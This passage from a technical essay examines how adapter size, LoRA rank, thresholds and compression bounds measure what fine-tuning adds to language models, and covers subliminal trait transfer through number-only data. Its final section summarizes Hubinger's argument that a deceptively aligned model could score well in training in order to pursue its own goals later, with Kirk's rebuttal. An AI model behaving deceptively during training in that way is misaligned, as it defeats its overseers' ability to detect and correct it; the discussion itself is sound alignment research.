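Neither projection uses any information about the task, and directions that do use it give lower numbers. In *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023), researchers trained language models in a subspace fitted to each task and came close to the performance of full fine-tuning. The results were unstable and depended on the initial values until the researchers averaged 16 sets of trained values. A fitted subspace already contains some information about the task, which d does not count.

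The number of dimensions needed also depends on the starting point, because it leaves out whatever the network had already learned. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (2021) trained a small convolutional network normally for 4, 8 or 16 steps, then restricted further training to a random slice of parameter space through the point it had reached. The longer the initial training, the fewer dimensions the slice needed to reach high accuracy.

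### What the 90% rule asks for

The threshold in these experiments is 90% of the accuracy that full fine-tuning reaches. It isn't equally strict for every task, because it doesn't account for how many answers a model would get right by guessing. *GLUE* (2018), the collection of language tests that includes both tasks, reports that 68% of MRPC's sentence pairs have the same meaning and 63% of QQP's question pairs do not. A model that always gives the more common answer therefore scores 68% on MRPC.

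The table below shows how much of the improvement over guessing is needed to meet the 90% rule. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) gives the exact class shares for the development sets, the examples researchers use to check accuracy. The QQP accuracy is that of a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020). The two MRPC accuracies are assumptions, though Aghajanyan and colleagues also use one of them, 85%, to illustrate the rule.

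| Task | Always guessing the commoner class | Full fine-tuning | 90% threshold | Share of the improvement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 68.4% | 85% | 76.5% | 49% |
| MRPC | 68.4% | 90% | 81.0% | 58% |
| QQP | 63.2% | 91.5% | 82.4% | 68% |

When full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy on MRPC, an adapter needs only half of the gain over guessing to meet the threshold. The development set has 408 pairs, so this is about 33 more correct answers than guessing would give. MRPC's low intrinsic dimension is therefore probably due in part to a more lenient threshold.

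The 90% rule fails on MRPC when full fine-tuning reaches less than 76% accuracy, because the threshold then falls below the 68.4% that a model gets by always answering "same meaning". Aghajanyan and colleagues dropped copies of RoBERTa-Base from their pretraining experiment if full fine-tuning could not beat always guessing the more common class. That check would still admit a copy with 74% accuracy, whose threshold would be 66.6%, so always answering "same meaning" would pass.

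A measure that gives guessing a score of zero solves the problem. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) gives the example of CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where always choosing the more common answer yields 69% accuracy but a score of 0 on the Matthews correlation, which corrects for unequal classes. Li and colleagues made a similar adjustment for games by shifting each reward scale so that its minimum was zero, but they used plain accuracy for classification. This matters little for MNIST, where guessing among the ten digits is right only about 10% of the time.

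Prasad and colleagues used one accuracy threshold for every kind of worked solution, rather than thresholds relative to each kind's maximum accuracy, because those maximums differed. They set it at 90% of the best accuracy that any kind reached with a full-size adapter after one pass through the training problems. This gave 63.0% for the larger Gemma model. But they scored the adapters on the training problems, after six or seven passes. The model trained on bare answers met the threshold only with the largest adapter, which had 5.2 billion parameters, and it solved 14.9% of the test problems. The 5.2 billion figure therefore mostly measures how many parameters are needed to memorize the training answers.

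### Placement, step size and stopping time

Two adapters with the same number of trainable parameters can have them in different parts of the model. For each target size, Prasad and colleagues considered adapting only the query and value matrices, all attention matrices, all MLP matrices, or everything, and used whichever option came closest to the target. Neighboring points on their curve may therefore differ in placement as well as size. This could matter because Tan and colleagues found that placement can change the capacity of equal-sized adapters by half.

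Placement also matters for tiny adapters. Morris and colleagues found that sharing parameters among neighboring matrices of any type worked better than sharing them only within a type. They also got better results by using fewer parameters per matrix and sharing them less. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which compares adapters from one parameter to tens of millions, instead shares one set of parameters across every matrix in its version of TinyLoRA, so a 13-parameter adapter in that version is a different intervention from one in Morris and colleagues' version.

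Learning rates cause trouble because the same rate moves large and small adapters by different amounts. In *How Low Can You Go*, each training step changes the small matrix R inside a TinyLoRA adapter by about

η × r × √u

where η is the learning rate, r is the rank and u is the number of trainable parameters. At the same learning rate, an adapter with 100 numbers moves R ten times as far per step as an adapter with one. The researchers therefore set the learning rate separately for each size to keep this distance equal. Morris and colleagues instead tried seven rates at every size and averaged over three random seeds. Prasad and colleagues used one rate for all sizes of adapter on a given model, and chose it from runs at full size. A small adapter could miss the threshold because that rate suits it badly.

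LoRA's scaling factor α/r has a similar effect. If α stays at 32, the factor falls from 8 at rank 4 to 1/64 at rank 2,048. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) shows that gradients collapse at high rank under this rule. It proposes dividing α by the square root of r instead, which makes the factor shrink much more slowly. With this change, higher ranks gave better results in tests on Llama 2 with 20,000 instruction examples, and an ordinary rank-4 adapter did not match them at any learning rate.

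*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) measures how many directions an adapter uses when RoBERTa is trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the scaling parameter α held at 8, adapters of rank 64 and 768 often used about as many directions as adapters of rank 8 or 16. With α set to twice the rank, the rank-768 adapter used more than 100, and full fine-tuning used more than 400. Finding no benefit from higher ranks at a fixed α therefore doesn't show that the task has low rank, because a fixed α can keep larger adapters from using their extra capacity.

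The effect of the projection also depends on the optimizer. Li and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates does not affect plain gradient descent, but that Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step for each coordinate separately, follows a different path after a rotation. Two random projections that span the same slice can therefore lead Adam to different solutions.

A longer training run can lower the minimal rank, because small adapters often keep improving slowly after larger ones have leveled off, as Thinking Machines Lab observed. A longer run can also raise it. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), which concerns tasks that take a model many turns of conversation, a rank-32 adapter's loss on late turns rose after the third pass through the data, while the loss of full fine-tuning kept falling.

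Finally, a parameter count leaves out the number format. An adapter with 40 parameters at 32 bits each takes 1,280 bits, and one with 60 parameters at 16 bits each takes 960, so the first is smaller by parameter count but larger in bits. The format matters in practice, since Morris and colleagues found that 32-bit numbers worked better than 16-bit ones for the same total size.

### When a higher rank does worse

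A minimal rank is easy to interpret if every higher rank also reaches the threshold. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (2025), Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained LoRA adapters for RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on three GLUE tasks, with ranks from 1 up to the full width of the layer. At each rank they tried learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² and kept the one with the best validation score.

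They measured the stable rank, which compares the total size of a change with the size of its largest component:

stable rank = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

Singular values are the strengths of a matrix's separate directions. If a change has four directions with strengths 3, 1, 1 and 1, its ordinary rank is 4 but its stable rank is 12/9, or about 1.3. Four equally strong directions would give a stable rank of 4.

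The stable rank of the adapters' changes grew much more slowly than the nominal rank and stayed within a narrow range. Accuracy was good as long as the stable rank of the adapted weights stayed close to that of the pretrained weights, but it fell beyond a point that varied with the task and the model. Even at full rank, where an adapter could represent any change that full fine-tuning makes, training often did not come close to the result of full fine-tuning.

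Awofeso and colleagues attribute this to optimization. They argue that LoRA works well because training keeps its changes small and close to the structure of the pretrained weights. Thinking Machines Lab found that high-rank adapters learned much like full fine-tuning on larger models and datasets, so high-rank adapters do not always fail. Where they do, a researcher who tests only high ranks may wrongly conclude that no adapter is enough.

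The same pattern appears in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every rank in all three domains tested. In the travel domain, a language model's ratings of task success fell from 3.69 to 3.10 as the rank rose. The paper's second piece of evidence is that even an ideal rank-128 adapter would reproduce less than half of full fine-tuning's change to each weight matrix. This evidence is weaker, because a different, lower-rank change might produce the same behavior.

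### Subliminal learning

Rank can also determine whether a behavior appears at all. In subliminal learning, a phenomenon that Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. They instructed a "teacher" copy of the model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
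2. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" copy on those examples, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They put 50 questions about the student's preferences to it 100 times each, and counted how often its answers named the animal.

They repeated this for LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, generally with six independently generated datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the animal.

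| Animal | Before fine-tuning | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 15.4 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 10.3 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

The effect rose and then fell with rank, and full fine-tuning removed it. For the cat preference, a threshold of 30% gives a minimal rank of 8, but ranks of 32 and above do not reach it. The order of the animals also depends on the threshold. The eagle preference has the lowest minimal rank, 4, at a threshold of 20%, but at 30% its minimal rank is 64, higher than the cat's 8 and the wolf's 32.

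Minimal rank can also overstate how many directions a behavior needs, because training may require a much higher rank to find the behavior than is needed to store it. When Nief and colleagues kept only the strongest direction of each trained adapter change, they recovered most of the effect for adapters of rank below 64. A rank-1 change can therefore carry most of the wolf preference, but a student trained at rank 1 named wolves in only 1.2% of answers.

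The measured result depends as much on the prompt as on the rank. At rank 32, the wolf student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as in fine-tuning, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

Calling these results an artifact may be too strong. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, so they could not fully separate the effect of rank from that of step size. They also counted only answers that contained the animal's exact name, which misses related ones such as "wolverine", a frequent answer from the wolf students. Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. Still, students trained at different ranks with the same data and objective developed different preferences, so what a model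 learns beyond its training task can depend on the size of the adapter.

### Three sizes for the same mathematics test

Published figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, vary widely. The bit counts for the two adapters are calculated at 16 bits per parameter.

| Study | Model | Score reached | What the researchers added | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91% on test problems | 13 numbers, trained on rewards | 208 |
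| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Olmo3-32B, pretrained only | 72.2% on test problems | a complete program | 4,358 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, pretrained only | 63.0% on training problems | 1.49 million numbers, trained on worked solutions | about 24 million |

The models' scores before training explain much of the difference between the rows. The three estimates of Qwen's score before training range from 76% to 91.6%, all above the scores required in the other two rows, so Qwen would need no added numbers to reach either threshold. The Olmo and Gemma models had not yet been through the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and the untrained models in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

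The gap between 208 and 4,358 bits exists mostly because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the script that runs the model, while the 208 bits cover only the 13 numbers. Adding one of their scripts to those numbers would give a program of roughly 2,300 to 8,600 bits, a range that includes 4,358.

Prasad and colleagues could not have found a number close to 13. Their smallest adapter was a rank-1 LoRA on the query and value matrices, and the lowest figure they report for any task is 400,000 numbers. Their model also learned from worked solutions instead of rewards, and Morris and colleagues found that learning from worked solutions takes much larger adapters. When Prasad and colleagues inserted two irrelevant steps into each short explanation, the size required also rose, from 3.9 million to 533 million numbers, although the problems and final answers stayed the same.

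The results also vary between models in a single study. Under the 90% rule, Morris and colleagues' results table implies an intrinsic dimension on GSM8K of zero for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, at most 16 for the 3-billion-weight one, and between 196 and 392 for a 7-billion-weight model specialized in mathematics. The specialized model needs the most because it starts from 65.5%, compared with 88.2% for the general 7-billion-weight model. These figures are rough because the starting and fully fine-tuned scores come from separate experiments by Zeng and colleagues. School mathematics is unlikely to be more complex for the mathematics model. Much of what the adapter adds may be the ability to finish an answer in the expected form.

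### Whether the order is more reliable than the numbers

Prasad and colleagues accept that the absolute values depend on the method, but argue that the relative order of different kinds of solution is what matters. They use one threshold for every kind to keep the comparison fair. This order predicted test accuracy about equally well under several thresholds. Li and colleagues expected most of their conclusions to hold under a somewhat higher or lower threshold.

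These checks change the threshold but not the adapter. Prasad and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of adapter would give the same order, and the BERT-Large figures show that changing the projection can reverse an order. An order is more reliable when the gaps are large. Changing the projection altered Aghajanyan and colleagues' figures by a factor of up to 2.4, so a 16% difference between two tasks means little, but the 250-fold difference Li and colleagues found between real and random digit labels would be very hard to reverse this way.

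The order may also differ between models. Prasad and colleagues measured the same 14 kinds of solution on Gemma models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, and the rank correlation between the two sets of figures was 0.77. Long solutions written by Google's Gemini needed fewer numbers than short explanations in the larger model (2.55 million against 3.92 million) but about 30 times as many in the smaller one (31.45 million against 1.03 million). Some of this difference is real, because conditional complexity depends on the model. Some probably comes from coarse measurement, because the 14 kinds of solution gave only six distinct figures on the smaller model.

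Comparable measurements would need several things in common:

- The same pretrained checkpoint, with its score before adaptation measured using the same prompt and scoring program as the score afterwards.
- Scores on held-out problems, corrected for guessing, and a full curve of score against size like the ones Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot, so that readers can apply their own threshold.
- A separate search for the learning rate at each size, a stated rule for α, and training that continues until the score stops improving.
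- Several random seeds, with a size counted as sufficient only if most runs succeed.
- At least two kinds of adapter or projection, with sizes in bits, including the script, and with a gap between behaviors treated as a tie if the two methods disagree about its direction.

Prasad and colleagues tested about 30 adapter sizes for each of 14 kinds of solution on the larger Gemma model, or about 420 training runs. Repeating them with four learning rates and three seeds would take about 5,000 runs. Aghajanyan and colleagues saved computation in some experiments with a binary search, which would need only about five sizes per behavior instead of 30. But a binary search is reliable only if every adapter above the minimal size also works, and the cat and wolf preferences show that this can be false.

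## Whether low conditional complexity predicts generalization

A measure of a behavior's complexity is more useful if it predicts how well the fine-tuned model will do on new inputs, and learning theory gives a reason to expect that it does. A model that fits thousands of examples after absorbing very little information could not have memorized them, so it has probably found a pattern that also holds for new examples. Theorems turn this idea into guarantees, but the guarantees are too weak to be informative for adapters of ordinary size, where the evidence is experimental.

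### The bound for a description of L bits

If someone writes a program before seeing any examples, its training error is usually close to its true error. The training error is the share of n independent training examples it gets wrong, and the true error is its chance of failing on a new input. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the training error is at least t below the true error is at most e^(−2nt²).

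A trained model needs a stronger argument, because training selects a program that does well on the examples, and the best of many programs may simply have been lucky. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, give an elementary proof that covers every program at once:

1. Before seeing the examples, fix a code that gives every possible program its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another.
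2. Allow a total failure probability ε, and give each program with an L-bit string a share of ε × 2^(−L). With such a code, the shares add up to at most ε.
3. For each program, choose t so that Hoeffding's limit equals the program's share: e^(−2nt²) = ε × 2^(−L).
4. Solve for t.

With probability at least 1 − ε, every program then satisfies

true error − training error ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/ε)) / (2n))

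Because this holds for all programs at once, it also holds for whichever one training selects. The table gives the limit for ε = 0.05 and 7,500 training examples, about the number in GSM8K.

| What training adds | Bits | Largest gap between true and training error |
|---|---|---|
| One number at 16 bits | 16 | 0.03 |
| 13 numbers at 16 bits | 208 | 0.10 |
| An adapter of 500 numbers at 16 bits | 8,000 | 0.61 |
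| A rank-1 LoRA adapter on Llama-3.1-8B | 42 million | 44 |

If a 208-bit adapter solves 91% of the training problems, its accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at least 81%, with 95% confidence. The bound becomes vacuous at about 21,600 bits, meaning that it allows any error rate from 0 to 1. The last row is vacuous by a factor of 44.

L counts only choices that depend on the training examples. A script written beforehand adds nothing to L, so the relevant size of the 13-number adapter is 208 bits rather than the several thousand bits of a complete program. If researchers use the examples to choose among 400 adapter designs, specifying their choice adds about 9 bits.

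A held-out test gives a tighter guarantee than the compression bound and takes less effort. With GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 3.4 percentage points, whatever the adapter's size. The compression bound is interesting mainly because it explains why small descriptions generalize.

### Why the pretrained model must not depend on the examples

The 208 bits describe a model only to someone who already has the pretrained weights. The coding scheme can include those weights without adding bits if they were fixed independently of the fine-tuning examples.

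The proof fails at its first step if the code is designed after seeing the examples. Suppose a researcher sees the 7,500 examples, builds a lookup table of their answers, and then designs a code that represents the table with one bit. The table makes no training errors, so with L = 1 the formula would limit its true error to 1.6%, but it fails on nearly every new problem. A pretrained model that has memorized the fine-tuning set can invalidate the proof in the same way.

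This is a practical problem for public benchmarks. For example, the post-training of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B included GSM8K training data, so a bound for a small adapter added to either final model would not be valid if it were computed from those same problems. A bound computed from problems written after the model's release would be valid. Pretraining on other school mathematics does not invalidate the bound, and is presumably why the adapter can be small.

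Even when the condition holds, the bound may explain little. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on one part of a dataset, then computed the bound from the other part without counting the complexity of the trained network. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the guaranteed error from 58.2% to 16.6%. But nearly all the learning had happened in the first step, so the bound amounted to testing that network on held-out images. Similarly, if Qwen already solves about 90% of GSM8K problems before training, a bound for its 13-number adapter covers the small change from training but doesn't explain the original ability.

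### From intrinsic dimension to a bound

*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) provided the framework that connects compressed networks to such bounds. Suppose a smaller network has q parameters, each with r possible values, and reproduces a trained network's outputs on the m training examples to within a tolerance. The smaller network's true error then exceeds the trained network's training error by at most order √(q log r / m), where the training error also counts examples classified correctly by only a small margin. For 13 numbers of 16 bits, q log₂ r is 208, the same L as before.

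The framework allows a "helper string" that doesn't count toward the compressed size, provided it is fixed before anyone looks at the training examples. Arora and colleagues suggest using the random starting weights as this string and compressing only the difference between them and the final weights. Their guarantee covers only the compressed network, and the original might behave differently on new inputs.

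Aghajanyan and colleagues put the pretrained weights and the seed of the random projection into the helper string. A model trained inside a random slice needs no further compression, because its d trained numbers already determine it exactly. The gap is then of order √(d/m), whatever the size of the pretrained model. Aghajanyan and colleagues treat the number format as a constant, but it matters when the formula is used with real numbers. At 32 bits per number and ε = 0.05, the basic bound gives the following for RoBERTa-Large:

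| Task | Trained numbers | Bits | Training examples | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 207 | 6,624 | about 3,700 | 0.79 |
| QQP | 774 | 24,768 | about 363,000 | 0.15 |

MRPC has a lower intrinsic dimension than QQP but a far weaker guarantee, because it has about a hundredth as many examples. If the QQP model's training accuracy equals the 82.4% threshold, its true error is at most about 33%. Always answering "different" gives an error of 37%, so even the stronger guarantee is only slightly better than that baseline.

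In Aghajanyan and colleagues' experiments, saved copies of RoBERTa-Base with a lower d90 tended to have higher test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The copies differ in how long they were pretrained, and longer pretraining could both lower d90 and improve generalization without one causing the other. The theorem also applies only to models trained inside the slice. Aghajanyan and colleagues leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning in effect stays in such a low-dimensional space.

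### Bounds for larger networks

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reported the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for networks of practical size. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it guaranteed an error of at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. According to the paper, compressing a network to about a tenth of that size would give a sharp bound.

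Three later studies led by Sanae Lotfi made the descriptions much smaller or the number of examples much larger. The 2022 study trained networks in a random slice, limited each trained number to a few values, and used arithmetic coding to store the common values in fewer bits. One MNIST classifier took 0.38 kilobytes, which guaranteed an error of at most 11.6%. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the error bound was 100% for every size of slice, because any network that fit the random labels took more bits to store than the labels themselves.

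The upper bound on a CIFAR-10 classifier's error was 58.2% when training started from random weights. It fell to 35.1% when training started from a network trained on ImageNet, so that only the change from that network had to be encoded. Lower conditional complexity therefore gave a better guarantee on the same task, although the bound covers only the fine-tuning and not what the network learned from ImageNet.

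The 2023 study applied the method to language models with SubLoRA, which trains the entries of a LoRA adapter within a random subspace. Lotfi and colleagues pretrained GPT-2-sized models this way from random weights, so their bounds don't measure complexity conditional on a pretrained model. Because the words in a document depend on one another, they counted whole documents as the independent examples. For the 124-million-weight model, the bound guaranteed an expected loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing.

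SubLoRA had the best guarantee, but its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2 had a much lower loss of 4.35 bits, although its guarantee was a useless 70.76 bits. A long description is therefore no evidence that a model generalizes badly.

In a smaller experiment, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with 30,000 trainable parameters. On QQP, the guaranteed upper bound on error was 35.3% when they started from the pretrained model and 71.7% when they started from random weights. On CoLA, the bounds were 38.9% and 53.4%. Always giving the more common answer yields an error of about 37% on QQP and 31% on CoLA, a stricter baseline than the 50% guessing error they use. Pretraining lowered both bounds considerably, but only the QQP bound beats the stricter baseline, by about 2 percentage points, so only that bound shows that the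 model learned anything.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as data points. Their proof allows each token to depend on the ones before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could describe every weight of a Llama 2 model at 2 bits per weight and still guarantee an error well below 100%. The 7-billion-weight version takes roughly 14 billion bits, which adds about 6 percentage points to its measured error in predicting the next token, for a guaranteed error of at most 47.5%. For the 70-billion-weight version, the addition is about 20 points and the guarantee is at most 58.3%.

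Because these descriptions include the whole model, it doesn't matter that nobody outside Meta knows which texts Llama 2 trained on. The tradeoff is a narrower guarantee, which covers new continuations of the contexts in the dataset but not new contexts.

| Study | What takes up bits | What is free | What counts as an example | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | coded numbers in a random slice | random starting weights | images | 58.2% (CIFAR-10) |
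| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | coded numbers in a random slice | network trained on ImageNet | images | 35.1% (CIFAR-10) |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | coded numbers behind a LoRA adapter | random starting weights | documents | 96.4% (next token) |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | coded numbers behind a LoRA adapter | pretrained GPT-2 | question pairs | 35.3% (QQP) |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | every weight, at 2 bits | nothing | tokens | 47.5% (next token) |

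Two newer papers give generalization bounds for adapters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training on rewards that a program can check, as in mathematics. Standard LoRA does not compress enough to give a useful bound there, so the paper uses TinyLoRA, which can train as few as one number. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) studies LoRA with random factors and proves that the generalization gap grows at most roughly as √(r/N), for rank r and N examples. It also constructs a case where the gap is that large, so the rate cannot be improved in general. At that rate, raising the rank from 1 to 16 quadruples the possible gap unless the researcher also collects 16 times as many examples.

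### Fourteen ways to write out a solution

Prasad and colleagues test whether low conditional complexity predicts generalization in a setting where the theorems give only vacuous bounds. Their smallest complexity figure for the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model on GSM8K is about 24 million bits, but a useful bound from the 6,200 training examples in that condition would require fewer than 18,000 bits.

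They used larger models to write solutions to the GSM8K training problems in 14 ways. For each way, they measured the intrinsic dimension, then fine-tuned the model at full capacity and tested it on GSM8K's test problems and five harder sets. The harder sets vary the wording and difficulty, add irrelevant sentences or use harder arithmetic. The overall accuracy is the geometric mean over all six sets. The table shows seven of the 14 ways.

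| Form of the solutions | Trainable numbers needed (millions) | Average length in tokens | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that a computer executes | 1.49 | 189 | 46.2% |
| Program that the model simulates | 1.49 | 388 | 38.9% |
| Unrestricted explanation | 2.05 | 222 | 42.0% |
| Short explanation | 3.92 | 94 | 32.6% |
| Equations only | 533 | 43 | 22.1% |
| Short explanation with 8 irrelevant steps | 1,969 | 879 | 11.7% |
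| Answer only | 5,246 | 9 | 7.2% |

The rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. Prasad and colleagues compared intrinsic dimension with three alternatives, including token perplexity and total codelength. Token perplexity measures how poorly the pretrained model predicts the solutions' tokens on average. Total codelength is the length of a whole solution when encoded using that model.

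| Predictor of overall accuracy | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower intrinsic dimension | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Lower token perplexity | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Greater length | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Lower total codelength | −0.17 | −0.18 |

Total codelength fails because longer solutions take more bits even if each step is easy to predict. It is also measured before any training, so it leaves out how quickly the model learns the pattern.

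The result does not depend much on the threshold. With thresholds at 70%, 80% and 90% of the best accuracy after one pass through the data, the correlations for the larger model were 0.93, 0.94 and 0.93. A threshold based on validation accuracy gave 0.94. For the smaller model, the four correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.75.

Intrinsic dimension predicts accuracy mostly by separating good ways of writing solutions from bad ones. Six of the 14 ways had an intrinsic dimension below 3 million, and their overall accuracies ranged from 38.2% to 46.2%. Within this group, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and accuracy is only about 0.2. With 14 data points, intrinsic dimension's advantage over perplexity (0.93 versus 0.82) could also be partly luck, although it beat perplexity on both models.

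Two further experiments support this. When Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the unrestricted explanations with ones that led to wrong answers, the intrinsic dimension rose from 2.05 million to 257 million and overall accuracy fell from 42.0% to 29.2%. They also tested four ways of writing solutions to puzzles such as counting rectangles and continuing number sequences. Giving only the answer had the lowest intrinsic dimension, 0.40 million, and worked best. Ranking the four ways by intrinsic dimension matched the order of their performance, while ranking them by perplexity or length gave exactly the reverse order. A random ordering of four items would be correct one time in 24, so this evidence is suggestive rather than strong.

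The 5.2 billion parameters for bare answers exceed the model's size because a full-rank LoRA adapter has twice as many parameters as the square matrix it changes.

### Predicting the gap from the training run

Prasad and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, propose a measure that takes less compute, the prequential regret. It is the prequential codelength of the training labels minus the codelength of those same labels under the final model. The excess description length subtracts the codelength of fresh labels instead.

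Blier and Ollivier had the intuition that the message must somehow contain a description of the trained model, because Bob has the model after decoding the labels. Yang and colleagues make this precise by proving that the expected regret is at least the expected number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, using the best code for the weights this training procedure tends to produce from those inputs. This number excludes random choices in training that the labels do not determine.

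The theorem requires the final model to give the training labels at least as much probability as an observer would if they knew only the inputs, the final weights and the training procedure. This condition is plausible if the model fits its training data well and many sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It can fail if the model underfits, or if it memorizes so thoroughly that the labels can be inferred from the weights. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network.

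Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error, but it is vacuous at every sample size. The bound applies to a fixed pool of examples split at random into training and test sets, and its description of a model includes the split. If a model gets every training label right and every test label wrong, the chance that a random split would put all its errors in the test set is 1 divided by the number of possible splits. The bound excludes only outcomes less likely than a small fraction of that chance, so it never excludes this outcome, even when the regret is zero.

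The evidence that the regret predicts generalization therefore comes from experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, varying the network's depth and the training settings. On CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, in both loss and error rate. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate. Three badly underfit networks on CIFAR-100 had a negative regret, although a description length cannot be negative.

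Part of this correlation is built in. Subtracting the two definitions gives

regret = excess description length + n × (test loss − training loss)

so the regret contains the gap in loss that it is supposed to predict. The regret is still useful, because it needs no separate test set. Each new block of labels tests the model trained on the earlier blocks. But a high regret can mean either that the model memorized its examples or that it learned a lot that generalizes. All of these networks were image classifiers trained from scratch, and Yang and colleagues leave language models to future work.

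### Unfamiliar inputs and rival solutions

The bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. In the tests by Prasad and colleagues, the model trained on unrestricted explanations solved 67.5% of the ordinary GSM8K test problems but averaged 38.2% on the five harder sets. The model trained on executed programs solved fewer of the ordinary problems (62.8%) but averaged higher on the harder sets (43.4%). A bound computed from the training problems applies only to the ordinary test problems.

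The bound is too loose to rule out failures on rare inputs, even when those inputs come from the same source as the training examples. With 7,500 examples and ε = 0.05, it leaves a margin of 1.4 percentage points even for a program that takes no bits, so a model could fail on every request of a kind that makes up 1% of the total and still satisfy the bound.

The bound also does not predict which solution training will find. Suppose a CoinRun agent trains on 7,500 levels, and that "move right" takes 100 bits to describe given the pretrained model while "get the coin" takes 200. Both solve every training level. With ε = 0.05, the first has a true error of at most 7% and the second of at most 10% on levels where the coin is at the far end, as in training. Both bounds hold whichever solution the agent learned. On levels where the coin is elsewhere, "move right" often fails, even though its bound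 is lower.

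## Whether conditional complexity ranks candidate goals

A generalization bound that covers both "move right" and "get the coin" doesn't determine which goal training will produce. If training favors simple solutions, a complexity measure could in principle predict which one. The debate over which motives advanced AI systems might acquire relies on the same idea, but the complexity of those motives is much harder to measure than that of a preference for moving right.

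### Three ways to score perfectly

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), an edited talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, compares three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in training.

| Kind of model | Goal stored in the weights | Why it scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The full training goal | It pursues that goal directly |
| Corrigibly aligned | A pointer to the place where the model represents the training goal | It looks up the goal and pursues it |
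| Deceptively aligned | Any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins | It reasons that a good score will let it pursue its own goal later |

Hubinger divides each model into a world model (its knowledge of how things work), a planner and an objective. All three kinds of model need an equally good world model and planner, so he compares only the code length of their objectives.

The internally aligned model's code has to contain the whole training goal. The corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer to that goal, but an accurate pointer can be long too. Hubinger's example is a duckling that finds its mother by following the first thing it sees, a short rule that fails if a human raised the duckling. The deceptively aligned model's code contains only the simplest possible long-term goal. As the training goal becomes more complicated, the first two models' objectives get longer and the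 deceptive model's stays the same, so Hubinger expects the deceptive model to eventually have the shortest code.

The deceptive model needs more computation, because it has to work out what the training process rewards each time it acts. Hubinger thinks this disadvantage is unlikely to matter much. In an experiment he cites, language models barely large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data, so he expects developers to move away from training methods that favor fast algorithms.

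Robert Kirk questions this way of counting complexity in a comment on Hubinger's talk. He argues that to score well, the deceptive model must also represent the training goal, and its planner must have some way to refer to it. An aligned model could use that same reference as its objective, which would then probably be about as short as the simplest deceptive objective.

### Complexity given a good world model

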